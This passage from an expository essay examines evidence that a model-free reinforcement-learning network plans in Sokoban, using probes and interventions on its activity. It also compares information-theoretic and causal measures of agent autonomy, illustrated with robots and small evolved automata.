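In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. In 2019, Guez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to play it well, without giving it an explicit model of the game or a program for searching through moves. The network solved more levels when it had extra time before moving. This suggested that it was planning, though a complicated set of learned rules of thumb might have had the same effect.

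In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the same design and examined its internal activity. They counted an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. Engineers usually also require an explicit model, but this definition does not, so a network without one can qualify.

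The researchers used *linear probes*, very simple classifiers that learn to extract one piece of information from a network's activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether the player would push a box off it and in which direction. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes did far better than similar ones that received only the board. This comparison matters because a probe's success would not be evidence about the network if it could work out the answers from the board alone.

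Together, the predictions for all the squares formed routes linking boxes to targets. In the examples the researchers examined, the network extended these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the network had 15 extra rounds of processing, and its predictions of its own later moves improved.

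They then changed the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally chose, and a long one. During play, they added the pattern for "never" at the squares of the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They intervened on one of the network's three layers at a time. An intervention counted as a success if the player solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates in 200 levels of each type, with random patterns of similar strength for comparison.

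| Layer | Player's route, learned patterns | Player's route, random patterns | Box's route, learned patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns succeeded surprisingly often, and most of their results varied widely between patterns, so almost any disturbance sometimes diverts the player. The learned patterns still did much better in every case. The researchers marked only the start of the long route, and the network computed the rest. In a lookup table, changing the entry for one junction would change only that turn.

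This is strong evidence that the internal routes guide the player. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it rests mainly on examples of the network abandoning bad routes. The routes and the benefit from extra time also appeared at about the same stage of training, as one would expect if the network used the routes to plan.

Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any environment. Their method also depends on guessing which concepts the network might use. Sokoban makes this easier because each position in the network's layers corresponds to a square on the board. Engineers could try the same method on a delivery robot's network. They would train a probe to predict whether the robot will use the service corridor, then change that prediction and see whether the robot takes a sensible detour. If they found no such pattern,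 the robot might not be planning, or they might have chosen the wrong concept.

### Measuring how far a system determines itself

Some researchers have tried to measure autonomy itself. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, proposed a measure based on how well one can predict a system from its surroundings. It uses *entropy*, *H*, which expresses uncertainty in bits. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of zero. The measure is

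*A*<sub>*m*</sub> = *H*(*V*<sub>*t*</sub> | *E*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, …, *E*<sub>*t*−*m*</sub>) − *H*(*V*<sub>*t*</sub> | *V*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *E*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, …, *E*<sub>*t*−*m*</sub>)

Here *V*<sub>*t*</sub> is the state of the system at time *t*, *E*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is the state of the environment one step earlier, and the bar means "given". The first term is the uncertainty about the system's current state when the last *m* states of the environment are known. The second is the uncertainty that remains when the system's own previous state is also known. The difference is how much knowing the system's previous state reduces the uncertainty about its current one, once those environment states are known.

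Suppose a sign at every junction points left or right at random, and three robots respond to it differently. The first follows the sign. The second ignores it and alternates between left and right, with an equal probability of starting either way. The third turns at random.

| Robot | Uncertainty given the sign | Uncertainty given the sign and the robot's last turn | *A*<sub>1</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
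| Follows the sign | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Alternates | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Turns at random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A robot sensibly gets no credit on this measure for obeying the sign or for being unpredictable. But the robot that alternates gets the highest possible score for a choice between two turns, even though it follows a rule that somebody fixed in advance. The Defense Science Board would call that robot automated rather than autonomous. A clock would also score well, because the measure is of how far a system's own state determines what it does next.

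The result also depends on how much the system controls its environment. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues explain in a working paper on the measure that it works well when the system can't influence its environment. When the system controls its environment completely, they recommend leaving the environment out. For example, if a robot opens and closes all the doors around it, the state of the doors reflects the robot's own decisions. An observer who used the doors to predict the robot would be wrong to attribute its behaviour to them. A delivery robot is somewhere between these extremes, because it opens some doors and people open others.

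Memory causes another difficulty. Suppose a nurse tells the robot each morning which corridor to use, and it uses that corridor all day. Someone who knew only the last four states of the environment would find that the robot's own state decides the route and would credit it with one bit of autonomy, while someone who knew everything since the morning would credit it with zero. This example suggests why Bertschinger's 2009 research summary reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory on this measure.

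### Small automata that solve the same task

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compared this measure with many others on tiny artificial agents. Each agent had at most four internal units, all simple logic gates, between its sensors and its motors. Simulated evolution determined both the gates and their connections, so agents could solve the same task with very different wiring.

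The agents had to follow a path on which symbols marked the left and right turns. In the easiest version, each symbol always meant the same thing. In the second, the meanings of two symbols changed at random from trial to trial, so an agent had to discover and remember them. In the third, the meanings of four symbols changed. Albantakis ran 50 separate evolutions for each version and took one agent from each. All 50 agents completed every path in the easiest version, as did 31 in the second and 16 in the third. The comparison used these 97 successful agents.

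| Measure | What it captures | Result among the successful agents |
|---|---|---|
| Observed version of *A*<sub>4</sub> | How far the agent's own state determines its next state during the task | About 0 bits in the easiest version and 1 bit in the others, with little variation between agents |
| Causal version of *A*<sub>4</sub> | The same, when the sensors are set to every possible state equally often | Higher in the versions with changing symbols, but with large differences between agents |
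| Contribution of internal units | How much the internal units, as opposed to the sensors, cause the movements | Large differences between agents in every version |
| Integrated information, Φ | How far the parts of the agent constrain one another as a single whole | Zero for every agent without loops between its internal units |

The observed measure depended mainly on the task. It was roughly one bit where the agent had to remember what the symbols meant, and it hardly changed with how the agent stored that bit. The causal measures also depended on how the agent was built, because they are based on how a system would respond in any state it could be in, including states that never arise while it follows a path. The observed and causal versions of *A*<sub>4</sub> had a correlation of 0.70, so they broadly agreed but could rank individual agents quite differently.

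Albantakis prefers causal measures because they attribute autonomy to the mechanisms that produce behaviour. By these measures, two systems with equivalent behaviour can therefore differ widely in autonomy. That is a reasonable result, but the experiment can't show that causal measures are the right choice. Someone who thinks autonomy depends only on behaviour could accept every number in the table and conclude that the causal measures capture something other than autonomy.

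The agents also weren't strictly equivalent, because they all completed the paths but used different strategies. Two of the 16 agents in the hardest version didn't use the turn symbols at all. In Sifakis's terms, the agents could replace one another on those paths, but they didn't have the same policy. Some of the variation in the causal measures may reflect differences in behaviour that the success criterion didn't measure. Comparing agents that made exactly the same moves in response to the same inputs would better test what wiring alone contributes.

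Integrated information, a quantity from a theory of consciousness, is the clearest example of a property that depends on wiring. It is zero by definition for a network whose signals run in only one direction, however well the network performs. Agents with and without loops between internal units succeeded in all three versions of the task, so such loops aren't necessary for this behaviour. They could still be necessary for autonomy if an autonomous system must form a unified whole, as defenders of the biological view believe.

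Albantakis also objects to treating memory as a lack of autonomy. A measure that discounts everything an agent learned from its surroundings may end up measuring only random noise. This objection seems right. A delivery robot that remembers yesterday's flood can act on something other than what its sensors detect now, and there is no obvious reason why learning this from experience should make it less autonomous.

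Causal measures are harder to use because they require a complete description of how a system responds in each of its states, which is feasible for four logic gates but not for a robotaxi. An outsider can often observe only the system's behaviour. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) argues for measuring autonomy in systems already in use, whereas existing methods mostly apply during design and testing.

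### What behaviour forces and what it leaves free

Researchers could extend the theorems to cover part of self-awareness by including the robot's battery charge in the environment's "state", which can contain anything that affects what happens next. A robot that succeeded at long sequences of deliveries and recharging would then have to contain information about how driving drains its battery, for the same reason that it must contain information about the door. It might still have no module that monitors the battery or separates facts about itself from facts about the building.

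The theorems also don't show that the five functions on Sifakis's list must be separate. Nayebi derives "informational modularity" from tests that fall into distinct groups, such as finding routes and judging the battery. But the proof only requires the agent's memory to preserve the distinctions that each group needs, and a single network without separate parts could do that.

Planning is different, because an agent can have the necessary information without using it to compare courses of action. In the Sokoban experiment, researchers changed a plan inside the network and observed how the rest of the route changed, which provides evidence of planning that success at the game couldn't. This kind of test doesn't depend on how the system plans. In principle, engineers could run it on a conventional search program by changing the map the program uses. It therefore suits a functional specification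 better than a measure like Φ, which can give different scores to two networks that perform equally well.

None of these results shows that an agent must form its own goals. In the theorems, researchers supply every goal and examine how the agent responds. The Sokoban network learned from rewards that its trainers chose, and evolution selected the small automata for following a path. A hospital would need a different experiment to learn whether its robot weighs new goals against urgent deliveries. The hospital could change the robot's internal estimate of a delivery's urgency, leave everything else the same, and see whether the robot still adopts the goal of inspecting the corridor.
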